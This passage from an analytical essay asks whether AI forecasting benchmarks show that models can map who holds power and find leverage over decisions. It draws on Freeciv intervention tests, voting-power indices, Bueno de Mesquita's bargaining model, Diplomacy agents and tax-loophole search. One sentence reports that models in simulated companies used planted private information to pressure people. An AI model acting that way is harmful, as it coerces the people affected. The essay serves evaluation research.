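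This is weaker evidence of causal understanding than it seems, because the calculation doesn't use the outcome in the unedited game. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to events that happen half the time, with or without the gold. If it lowers its forecast to 80% when told about the gold, its expected gain is 0.07, which is more than any model achieved in the pilots, even though the gold had no effect. This kind of overconfidence is plausible here, given how poorly the models forecast the later turns.

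The *placebo test* used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the republic pilot. The model's Brier score was 0.169 at baseline, 0.165 when the question included an empty "if" clause, and 0.360 when it included the real condition. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that conditional wording alone doesn't explain the response, since the empty clause barely changed the score.

Opus's score with the real condition was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%, so the test doesn't show that Opus understood what a republic does. It also doesn't show that Opus moved its forecasts in the wrong direction, because the paper doesn't specify which version of the game supplied the outcomes for each score. If the 0.360 comes from the edited game and the 0.169 from the original, the edited game may have been harder to forecast. Opus's original forecasts could then have scored even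 worse on the edited game, which would make its intervention gain positive. If all three scores come from the original game, even a model that correctly foresaw big changes would score badly.

Lee and colleagues call the intervention results a demonstration rather than a fully powered benchmark. The game has fixed rules and its computer players are scripted, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Lee and colleagues also resolve each question with a single run of the game, although chance can make two runs differ. For future work, they propose running the game many times from the same starting point and scoring forecasts against how often each event occurs.

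### Right direction, wrong size

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), a larger Freeciv benchmark, fixes the main weakness of intervention gain by scoring the predicted change itself. It uses 475 worlds and 11 kinds of edit, such as giving a civilization gold or research points, or changing its attitude to a rival. From each saved game, it runs an unedited version, an edited version, and a placebo version with an edit that should make almost no difference. It subtracts a model's forecast for the unedited version from its forecast for the edited one, and compares this predicted effect with the actual difference between those two games.

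Ten of the 11 models beat chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, at least in the main setting, where they saw reports on every civilization. For size, Li and colleagues use a score they call *capture*:

capture = 1 − Σ |predicted effect − real effect| / Σ |real effect|

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. Predicting twice the actual effect every time also scores 0, and predicting three times the actual effect scores −1. All 11 models scored below zero in the main setting, so they did worse than if they had always predicted no effect. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3.

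The models mostly overreacted, as GPT-4 did with the survey experiments. Even placebo edits moved Opus 5's forecasts almost 90% as much as real edits did. The ForecastBench-Sim placebo hardly changed Opus 4.5's score, but it was an empty clause, while these placebos describe an actual, if unimportant, change to the game. A model may disregard an empty condition and still treat any specific change as important.

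Skill at ordinary forecasting carried over only partly to predicting the effects of changes. GLM-5.3 gave the best numerical forecasts of the unedited games and ranked second at predicting the size of effects, but only eighth at predicting their direction.

Knowing the rules helped much more. On capture, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from 447 other worlds. Even a predictor with complete knowledge of the game would score only about 0.39, because runs differ randomly. The model could therefore predict effects moderately well when given an explanation of how the world worked. No such manual exists for a city council, so a model would have to work out the council's rules itself.

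### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch sells a product that tries to produce causal forecasts about the real world without a simulator or a causal diagram. Its documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, distinguishes conditional forecasts, which are about how the world might turn out, from *decision forecasts*, which are about a choice the user controls.

Decision forecasts assume that a specific person makes the decision, that she supplies the relevant background, that she will decide soon, and that the decision is hard to reverse. FutureSearch drew these four assumptions from conditional forecasts that had gone wrong. If a committee decides instead, the forecaster starts to reason about what would have led the committee to its choice, as Opus did with the pause. The company acknowledges that it hasn't fixed that example.

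Confounding arises when a forecaster can learn something new about the world from a choice. If the decider has already told the forecaster everything that affects both her choice and the outcome, the forecaster learns nothing more from the choice, and the conditional and causal forecasts are the same. In practice, she may leave something out. For example, a grantmaker may give the most money to applicants who impressed her in person, without telling the forecaster about those impressions. Larger grants will then seem to get better results, even if the extra money achieves nothing.

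The method is a paragraph instructing the company's forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, forecast the outcome separately for each option, and assume that everyone else reacts realistically. For example, if a funder is considering giving $0, $100 or $1,000, the forecast should allow for other donors following her lead. An anonymous donation would not send them that signal, so its effect may differ. Any P(Y | do(X)) therefore depends on how someone brings X about.

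Grantmaking fits the four assumptions well, and FutureSearch promotes the product for that use. Some political choices fit too. For example, an opponent of the data centre who has a week to lobby one person decides alone and soon, and can't get the week back.

FutureSearch calls its forecaster "empirically validated" based on its track record on forecasts that events later settled. For causal forecasts, the company offers its own observation that the system's reasoning seems as good as a great human adviser's. It doesn't report comparing the predicted effects of decisions with measured ones. An accurate record on ordinary questions is a good start, but in the election example, a forecaster with such a record can still be wrong about what the winner changes.

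A funder could run a better test if she had 320 applications that she thought equally worth funding but money for only 160. She could choose by lottery and have the system forecast each project's chance of success with and without a grant. If grants raised the success rate from 30% to 45%, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She could compare the measured difference with the average difference that the system predicted. The trial still couldn't show what a grant did for any single applicant.

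## Finding leverage: whose choice would change the outcome

A funder who asks for a causal forecast already knows which action she wants to evaluate. Someone looking for leverage has to find the action first. That means comparing the people who could affect the outcome, the things that might change what they do, and the cost of each attempt. For an action a and a desired outcome Y:

leverage of a = [P(Y | do(a)) − P(Y | do(nothing))] / cost of a

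The numerator is the difference between two interventional forecasts. Both should allow for how everyone else would react, which is often the hardest part to estimate.

In the invented city, an opponent of the data centre could approach any of the seven council members, the planning director or the water utility. If she can think of five ways to approach each of them, she has 45 actions to compare, or 990 pairs if she can take two actions.

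Searching also makes forecasting errors more harmful. Suppose each of the 45 actions would really lower the chance of approval by 2 percentage points, and her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The action that looks best will seem to lower it by about 13 points, because random error exaggerated its effect the most. A model that reacts to a placebo almost as strongly as to a real change, as Claude Opus 5 did in the Freeciv games, would have trouble telling useful actions from useless ones.

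The formula doesn't show whether an action can be scaled up. A $10 batch of leaflets that raises the chance of success by 0.1 points has twice the leverage of a $10,000 campaign that raises it by 50 points, but 500 batches probably won't add 50 points. The formula also misses actions that work only in combination. When the director recommends approval, the council votes 5–2, so the project still passes if one supporter switches sides but fails if two do. The effort required also depends on who is acting, since a former colleague of the director can reach her with one phone call and a stranger may never get a meeting. Finally, the formula leaves out whether the action is legal and all consequences other than Y.

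### Fifty votes, forty-nine votes and one vote

Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Judging by vote counts, B seems nearly as powerful as A, and C seems to have hardly any power.

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power that gives a different answer. Imagine that the voters join a coalition one at a time. The *pivotal* voter is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which a voter is pivotal. Three voters can join in six orders:

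| Order | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. The indices are therefore two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, and the holder of one vote has as much power as the holder of 49. A can pass a measure with either B or C, but B and C can't pass anything without A.

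The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that a voter could defeat by leaving, regardless of order. A can do this in three coalitions (with B, with C and with both), while B and C can each do it in one, so A's share is three fifths and B and C have one fifth each. Both indices give B and C equal shares, but they give A different ones.

Both are calculated from the voting rules alone, so they ignore the voters' policy preferences. If A and B are rivals who never vote together, C decides whether A can pass anything, and B has no influence. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) makes this objection to the Shapley–Shubik index in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, because the index treats every coalition as equally plausible. For 162 European Union decisions, he compared forecasts that gave every participant equal influence with forecasts that used the index wherever unanimity wasn't required.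 Using the index raised the average error of his newest model from 22.8 to 25.8 points on a 100-point scale, but made almost no difference to his older model.

An index calculated from the voting rules alone can also miss the person who matters most. On the invented council, each of the seven members has an index of one seventh, and the planning director, who has no vote, has an index of zero. But four members follow her recommendation. Treated as a single bloc, they hold four of the seven votes and have an index of 1. An evaluator therefore needs the organizational map before using the index to find leverage.

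A member's vote can predict the outcome even when changing that vote wouldn't change the outcome. *The Prediction value* (2013) measures a member's importance by how much the expected outcome changes when an observer learns how that member voted. If one of the director's four followers votes yes, the council approves the project 5–2, and if he votes no, it refuses 6–1, so his vote predicts the outcome perfectly. Yet if he alone switched sides at the last minute, the project would still pass 4–3 or fail 5–2.

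A member can have the highest possible predictive importance and no power to change the result by himself. *The Prediction value* notes that these two measures can differ widely when members' votes depend on one another, but agree when they vote independently. It suggests an extension that uses each member's initial inclination instead of the final vote, which would also capture influence exerted during the discussion. This is still a conditional measure, so a member whose initial inclination matches the outcome may be persuasive or may just rely on the same sources of information as everyone else.

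### One model for forecasts and leverage

Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built a model that forecasts negotiated decisions and can also show whose change of position would change the outcome. The model needs three numbers for each participant: current position on a scale, potential influence, and *salience*, or how much priority the participant gives the issue.

One of his examples, from 1994, is the European Community's decision on how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Scholz and two colleagues at Australia's defence research organisation reprinted the inputs in 2011, in an attempt to rebuild the model. The last column below multiplies influence by salience:

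| Country | Preferred delay (years) | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 | 12.8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 | 6.4 |
| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| UK | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 |
| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |
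| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |

The original version of the model treats the negotiation as a series of contests between pairs. Suppose Germany presses the UK to accept 4 years. The UK's salience is 90, which in the model means a 90% chance that it resists and a 10% chance that it gives in. If it resists, the other countries back whichever side is closer to their own position. The countries at 4 years have a combined weight of 24.8 and those at 10 have 33.6, while those at 7 are equally far from both. Germany's chance of winning the contest is therefore 24.8 / (24.8 + 33.6), or about 42%. Its overall chance of getting its way is 10% + 90% × 42%, or about 48%.

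Germany compares the expected benefit of this challenge with that of leaving the UK alone, in which case the UK may stay where it is or drift towards the middle. The model makes the same comparison for both countries in every pair. If both expect to gain from a confrontation, it predicts conflict. If one expects to gain and the other to lose, the weaker side moves part or all of the way towards the other's position. Each country then accepts one of the offers it has received, the positions shift, and the next round begins.

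The forecast is the weighted median position, which has at most half the total weight on either side. For the car standards, Bueno de Mesquita's forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to negotiate longer. The countries settled on 8.83.

To look for leverage, an analyst changes one participant's numbers and runs the model again. Whose choice matters depends on which outcome somebody wants. The arithmetic is easiest before any bargaining, when the weighted median is 7 years. The countries at 4 and 7 together have a weight of 34.1, and those at 10 have 33.6. If Ireland, the lightest of the ten, moved from 7 to 10, the weights would become 33.6 and 34.1, and the median would rise to 10 years. Lowering the median to 4 is much harder, because no single country's switch would do it except a move by the UK, France or Italy from 10 to 4.

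Ireland's leverage is also fragile. If the experts had put the UK's salience at 95 instead of 90, the starting median would already be 10 years, and Ireland's move from 7 to 10 would not change it.

The inputs don't include how hard it would be to change Ireland's mind. Low salience might make Ireland easy to persuade, or might mean that Irish officials won't attend the meeting. Bueno de Mesquita's newer model comes a little closer to measuring this difficulty, with a fourth number for how much each participant prefers reaching an agreement to holding firm. Participants in the model also learn from one round to the next whether their rivals prefer compromise or coercion, and whether those rivals fight back when threatened.

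### The 90% claim

The best-known accuracy figure for the original model is about 90% in more than 1,700 cases. It comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, whom the Hoover Institution quotes as saying that the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known. But Feder wasn't a detached evaluator, since he had used the model well over a thousand times himself, according to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*.

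Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the 90% figure is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out that the government experts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that, by Feder's count, the model and the experts were both roughly right in 90% of cases, but the model was exactly right in about 60% and the experts in only half as many. Feder found that the model was right when the two disagreed.

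Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied how badly experts forecast politics, objected that a 90% hit rate is no achievement for someone predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answers by listing the questions, which include who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. The answers weren't obvious, but we can't tell from the list how well a simple rule would have predicted them.

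Tetlock also suspected that the model might do no better than averaging the experts' information. The European Union data allow a fair test of this, because each method can use the same inputs. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that the average of the participants' opening positions, weighted by influence and salience, did as well as or better than the more complex models tested on these data, including Bueno de Mesquita's original one. Bueno de Mesquita then added his new model to the comparison. The table gives average errors on a 100-point scale, with equal influence for every participant:

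| Method | 9 issues with complete data | 37 issues without an established policy | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Original model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Weighted average of opening positions | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |

The 37 issues are a subset of the 162, and the nine are separate. For the 162, nobody had estimated how firmly each participant would hold to its position, so Bueno de Mesquita gave everyone the middle value. Using the middle value on the nine issues raised the new model's error from 8.9 to 22.2, so the model might have shown a real advantage on the 162 if those estimates had been available. He also argues that the European Union is a poor setting for a model of coercive bargaining, since its members negotiate repeatedly and trade favours across issues. That is plausible, and the new model does better in the less cooperative cases. But nine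 issues are too few to establish a lead of three points over a simple average, and another group's bargaining model had an average error of 19.5 on the full set of 162.

The tie in accuracy between bargaining models and simple averages matters even more for estimating leverage. For the car standards, the weighted average of the opening positions is about 7.4 years. If Ireland moved from 7 to 10, the average would rise by 3 × 0.5 / 67.7 = 0.022 years, or about eight days, while the weighted median would rise by three years. Two methods can therefore be similarly accurate over many decisions and still give very different estimates of the effect of one country changing its position, so accuracy alone can't show which estimate is right for Ireland.

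Feder valued the model for more than its forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita quotes him as saying that "what if" runs indicated how much change was possible and how quickly, and that sensitivity tests gave analysts a list of political factors to watch. The published error rates don't measure how well the model serves these uses. A direct test would compare the predicted effect of an actor's shift with what happened when an actor shifted for reasons unrelated to the negotiation, such as a minister's sudden death.

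### Rebuilding the model

Bueno de Mesquita hasn't published the original model's code, which belongs to his former firm, but he says his publications contain enough mathematics for others to build something close. Scholz, Calbert and Smith tried to do so in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. They largely reproduced the 1994 car example, at least in who expected to gain from challenging whom, though one published graph matched only after they concluded that it was labelled with the wrong country. Their version gave wildly different results from the published ones for an example from a 1997 paper.

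Their version was also sensitive to an arbitrary number, the probability that a rival keeps its position if left alone. They needed a value of 1 to reproduce the 1994 results, but Bueno de Mesquita's later description of the model uses 0.5. Switching between these values moved Greece and Belgium into different categories of expected conflict or compromise with the Netherlands. An analyst looking for leverage could therefore get a different answer by changing a setting that doesn't describe any particular country.

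The rebuilt model's forecasts never settled either. Its median forecast for the car standards was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The forecasts after the first and seventh rounds were close to the real outcome, but a forecaster has to decide when to stop without knowing that outcome. Scholz and colleagues concluded that it would be premature to build software agents on the model. They didn't examine the newer version, which has its own rule for ending the game.

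Despite these problems, this is the clearest case of one method that both forecasts a political decision and finds leverage over it. It can do both because it represents the participants and their reactions explicitly. A language model's forecast of 65%, based on the news, may reflect the same factors, but it doesn't contain positions and weights that an evaluator can change one at a time.

### When AI systems have to act

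A more direct test lets an AI system try to change an outcome. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) had AI agents represent people with different priorities in a discussion about how to divide a budget. It measures each agent's influence by the similarity between the budget its person wanted beforehand and the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |preferred share − final share|

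The shares are percentages, and the sum is over all budget items. Agents that spoke later had more influence by this measure. Agents built on Claude had more influence than the others, and those built on Mistral had less.

An agent can have more leverage than another and still get its person a lower similarity score. Suppose a group would have divided its money 40/40/20 between three projects, but one agent persuades it to choose 60/25/15. The person this agent represents wanted 100/0/0 and scores 60. Another person wanted 40/40/20 and scores 80, although the group moved away from that position. Similarity is more convincing for comparing conditions across many discussions. If researchers vary the speaking order without regard to what people want, and the final budgets are closer on average to what the people whose agents spoke later wanted, the order probably made the difference. To measure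 one agent's leverage, researchers would have to rerun the discussion without that agent.

Games have a longer history as tests of this kind. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises. CICERO, an agent that Meta described in *Science* in 2022, combined a language model for the conversations with a planning system that predicted what the other players would do. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

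CICERO had to act on its predictions, which forecasting benchmarks don't require. But its score mixes several skills, and an agent can win through better tactics on the board without knowing whose support matters most. An evaluator could test for that knowledge separately by replaying a turn several times, changing a different rival's orders each time, to find which rival's choice affects the outcome most. The evaluator could then check whether the agent had identified that rival beforehand.

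Newer work has made Diplomacy easier to use as a test. Pozniak and Sania cite a 2025 system that lets any language model play the game with full negotiation. They also cite a large 2026 competition between autonomous negotiating agents, which they consider one of the few resources close to real diplomacy, although its bargaining is generic. Bargaining tests usually score success on only one or two dimensions, such as price. And when a buyer negotiates with a seller, there is only one person to persuade, so a good price is evidence of bargaining skill but not of the ability to find the right person to bargain with in a ministry.

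Little of this work concerns real foreign policy. Of the 12 relevant papers that Pozniak and Sania found, seven use games such as Diplomacy and *Civilization*. The other five study real-world statecraft, but judging by their titles, they mainly examine how models behave: whether they escalate conflicts, how their choices in war games differ from experts', whether they are biased about disputed territory, how they balance interests and ethics, and whether military decision support is safe. A 2025 benchmark of diplomatic preferences likewise measures what a model would choose. A model's preference for sanctions over force doesn't show whether it can predict if sanctions would work.

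Pozniak and Sania describe four gaps in these evaluations. The settings are too simple and rarely test whether an agreement lasts. Public datasets from real diplomacy are missing because states keep the records secret. The tests seldom score interpersonal skills such as building trust. Researchers also define success so differently that their results aren't comparable, for example when one scores a trade deal by its economic value and another scores a ceasefire by how long it holds.

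One proposal would break foreign policy into smaller tasks, with people making the decisions. In one task, the system maps the actors in a dispute with their interests and constraints. Evaluators would score how much the map covers, whether it cites its sources and marks uncertainty, and whether anyone important is missing. In another task, the system drafts policy options, and evaluators would score whether they are legal, cover the trade-offs and include ways to avoid escalation. These tests would be useful, but neither requires the system to estimate how much an option would change the outcome, so it could do well on both without finding leverage.

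Pozniak and Sania warn that better benchmarks could also improve systems for coercion and deception. Their search may have missed some evaluations because it relied mostly on titles and abstracts, covered public work up to April 2026, and couldn't include classified tests.

In simulated companies, models have used private information to pressure people, but the researchers had planted that information where the models would find it. These tests are evidence about what a model will do with leverage it is given, and much weaker evidence that it could find leverage in a real organization.

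### Leverage through rules

Sometimes the easiest way to change an outcome is to find a gap in the rules, without changing anybody's mind. Suppose the invented city requires a public hearing for any data centre larger than 10,000 square metres, and a developer applies to build two of 6,000 square metres each. The hearing no longer takes place because each building is under the limit, even though the council, the director and the opponents want the same things as before.

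Tax law offers more measurable cases because the benefit of exploiting a gap in the rules is an amount of money. In *Detecting tax evasion* (2016), Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues simulated tax schemes and audit policies that evolved in response to each other, with a known partnership scheme as the example. When audits improved, other schemes became more profitable, and the two sides went back and forth instead of settling. The researchers wanted to give tax authorities early warning of the next scheme. Their system searched a formal model of the rules, so it didn't have to interpret legal text, which is the harder part for a language model.

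The tax authority's reaction can change how much leverage a scheme has. Suppose a scheme saves a taxpayer $100,000 unless it is audited, and an audit cancels the saving and adds a $50,000 penalty. With a 30% chance of an audit, the scheme is worth 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $50,000 = $55,000 on average. If the authority notices the pattern and audits 80% of such returns, the scheme loses $20,000 on average. A model that computes only the $55,000 figure has found a gap in the rules but misjudged its leverage.

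To test language models, an evaluator could write a fictional tax code with ten deliberate gaps, ask a model to find them, and score its answers by precision and recall, as with a map of an organization. Lawyers would have to check any reported gap that wasn't planted, since the drafters may have left others by accident. Real law is harder to score because courts can reject an arrangement that follows a statute's wording but defeats its purpose. Deciding whether a gap exists may therefore require predicting how a judge would rule.

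## Whether prediction scores track mapping and leverage

A high forecasting score would be good evidence of political skill if forecasters could earn it only by understanding who holds power. Shevlane and colleagues don't spell out this inference, but it seems to need three premises:

1. Accurate forecasts of an institution require a model of who decides.
2. A model of who decides also shows what would change the outcome.
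3. Benchmark questions include enough cases in which such a model makes a difference.

If any of these is false, an AI model could score highly without being able to find leverage.

### Forecasting without knowing who decides

Cranmer and Desmarais (2016) argue in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* that political scientists should test a theory on data they didn't use to build it. A theory that gets the causes wrong should predict new cases badly, and so should one that only fits quirks of the old data. By the same logic, a language model that keeps forecasting a legislature's new votes accurately has probably got something right about how that legislature works.

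A model that predicts well may still have the causes wrong. When Cranmer and Desmarais applied their method to serious conflicts between states, models built only from patterns in the conflict record generally predicted better than models built from outside predictors. Adding outside predictors to the record-based models generally made their predictions worse, and many of the best-established variables in the literature contributed little.

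Suppose a legislature considers 100 bills and passes 90. A committee chair blocks the other ten by getting her committee to vote against them. One forecaster knows she does this and knows which bills she dislikes. Another has never heard of her, but reads a public tracker of how committee members plan to vote.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 90 bills that pass | Forecast for the 10 that fail | Brier score |
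|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the pass rate | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Knows about the chair | 99% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Reads the vote tracker | 99% | 10% | 0.001 |

The last two forecasters have identical scores, but only the one who knows about the chair can tell a lobbyist which committee member's change of mind would matter. The one who reads the tracker might send the lobbyist to any member.

A forecaster can also know who decides and still score badly. Suppose that in another legislature the chair alone decides every bill and passes half of them, but nobody can foresee which half. A forecaster who knows about her power can't do better than predicting 50% for each bill, which gives a score of 0.25. That is more than 200 times the tracker reader's score, although this forecaster knows whom to approach and the tracker reader doesn't. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions wouldn't reveal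 this forecaster's knowledge, because someone who knows nothing about the legislature can also answer 50% every time.

### Orbits without gravity

A physics experiment shows that this can happen with real neural networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

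The researchers then tested whether the network had learned the law of gravity, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network further on some examples of the force on a planet, had it predict the force in other cases, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a single mass, and did not include distance. The task was feasible, since a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

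The failure can be avoided. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of it to how the network encoded positions. After fixing the encoding, they trained networks that were given different numbers of past positions as input. A network given only the last two represented the force almost exactly. A network given 100 represented the force less precisely but the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly, and it made better long-range predictions.

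In this experiment, the better predictor had the poorer representation of the cause. Similarly, an ellipse fitted to Mars's past positions predicts where Mars will be next year, but not where it would go if the Sun lost half its mass.

Both studies used networks trained only on orbits, whereas current language models are trained on a great deal of text about physics and parliamentary procedure. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's path at 450 points, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and newer models might do better. These experiments show that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the causal law, but they leave open whether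 today's language models can identify who runs a legislature.

### When good decisions do require a causal model

By contrast, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

A simplified version of their method shows why. Suppose an evaluator has an agent bet on whether a bill will pass. The evaluator will make the chair support the bill with probability p, and will otherwise withdraw it, so that it certainly fails. If bills pass 80% of the time when someone makes the chair support them, this bill's chance is 0.8 × p. The agent should bet on passage only when that chance exceeds 50%, which happens when p is above 62.5%. An evaluator who sees the agent switch its bet at 62.5% can therefore recover the 80%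 figure (0.5 / 0.625), even if the agent never states a probability.

The evaluator can use similar bets to learn what the agent expects when the chair opposes a bill. If that figure is 10%, the agent is acting as if the chair's support raises a bill's chances by 70 percentage points, and this difference is the numerator of leverage. Richens and Everitt extend the idea to every variable that affects the agent's goal. They show that an evaluator can work out the whole network of causes from perfect decisions, including causes the agent can't observe. From slightly imperfect decisions, the evaluator can work out an approximate network, which may lack some weaker links.

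They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal that depends on the model's variables. This result is the best support for the premise that understanding an institution brings leverage. If an AI system learned how the chair affects bills in order to forecast them, it could use the same knowledge to get a bill passed or stopped.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must decide well after changes to any variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such changes. It knows what has changed but can't practise in the new situation. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the theorem doesn't cover a few finely tuned environments. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, which fits a forecaster who watches from outside but not a lobbyist, although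 Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended.

The tracker reader doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose the chair drops her objections on the morning of the vote, the tracker hasn't updated yet, and all ten bills pass. A forecaster who knows the chair's role and hears the news can raise all ten forecasts to 99%, for an overall score of 0.0001. The tracker reader still forecasts 10% for those bills and scores 0.08. The changes in the theorem also include hiding some of the agent's information, and if the tracker were hidden, its reader would know only the pass rate.

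An ordinary forecasting benchmark scores predictions of what happened when no one intervened to change a cause, so even a perfect score doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Editing saved games of Freeciv comes much closer, and the models tested that way mostly misjudged the size of an edit's effects.

Even an accurate account of who decides can be wrong about what would change the outcome. Suppose the chair blocks exactly the bills her party's leader dislikes, and the leader could also stop them later, in the full chamber. A forecaster who believes the chair decides will predict every failure correctly. But if a lobbyist acts on the same belief and wins her over, the leader will stop the bill anyway. If the chair does decide, the lobbyist still needs to know what might persuade her and how much effort it would take. A causal model contains those facts only if it covers the chair's motives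 as well as her power.

### What the questions never test

Many of the changes that the theorem calls for happen in real politics, where chairs retire, parties lose elections and courts strike down rules. A forecaster who relies on an old pattern will eventually make mistakes, and a benchmark that adds new questions for years will record them. Some question sets also contain many one-off policy decisions for which no tracker exists. It is therefore reasonable to think that knowing who decides improves benchmark scores at least a little.

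*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the 2024 theorem to agents that perform well only on average, sometimes choose at random and see only part of their environment. Its proof also uses bets, and it gives a more precise limit on how often an agent with a good average score can be wrong about lopsided ones. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that wins 76% of such bets, slightly less than the best possible 80%, must be choosing the better side about 93% of the time.

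That guarantee covers only the bets in the test. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between situations its goals never require it to tell apart. His bets are also about what follows from particular actions, which makes them interventional questions, and forecasting benchmarks contain very few of those.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in the board game Othello, and the networks' top choices were legal more than 99% of the time. When they trained one of the networks further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

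A question about whether a city council will approve a data centre has the same weakness. If the planning director and the mayor both want the project, a forecaster can get the right answer while wrongly believing that the council follows the mayor. The mistake affects the forecast only when the two disagree.

Such cases may be too rare to affect an overall score much. Suppose the identity of the real decision maker matters, and isn't obvious from the news, in 5% of a benchmark's questions. Suppose also that not knowing it raises the Brier score on those questions from 0.10 to 0.25. The overall score then gets worse by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, less than half of the 0.017 by which the best AI systems trailed the superforecasters in January 2026. A model could make up for this by forecasting share prices slightly better.

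### Correlations and general ability

Forecasting scores could still be useful if the models that forecast well also map organizations and find leverage well. An evaluator wouldn't need to show that one skill depends on the other, but she would need to give the same models both kinds of test, and ForecastBench has no mapping test.

The available correlations mostly compare one forecasting test with another. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 (p = 0.018) between forecasting scores on their Freeciv games and scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The Freeciv scores had a slightly higher correlation, 0.48 across 31 models (p = 0.007), with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability.

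The correlations vary with how far ahead the models had to forecast. Both were 0.63 at 30 turns, but at 150 turns they were 0.17 and 0.29, and neither was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues reasonably take the overall figures as a sign that the game measures something real. But the models' ability to read off facts already in the game report, which involves no forecasting, also correlated at 0.55 with the capabilities index.

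General capability alone can make scores on two otherwise unrelated tests correlate. The standard correction is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how two scores are related among models with the same general capability. For tests A and B and general capability G:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √[(1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²)]

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two tests, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with general capability. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between ForecastBench and the capabilities index, based on 23 models. If general capability were the only link, the game and ForecastBench would correlate at about 0.48 × 0.68 = 0.33, which is most of the 0.43. The partial correlation is about 0.16, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

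This calculation is rough, because the three correlations come from different sets of models and the 0.68 may not refer to the dataset questions alone. At 30 turns, the same calculation gives about 0.35, so the two tests may share some short-range forecasting skill. Both are forecasting tests, though, and a test of mapping would probably have less in common with ForecastBench than another forecasting test does.

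General capability has a similar influence on nearly every benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard, including four based on paid professional work or multi-step tasks. Among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The work-related benchmarks didn't form a separate group. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, though its data come from the same leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

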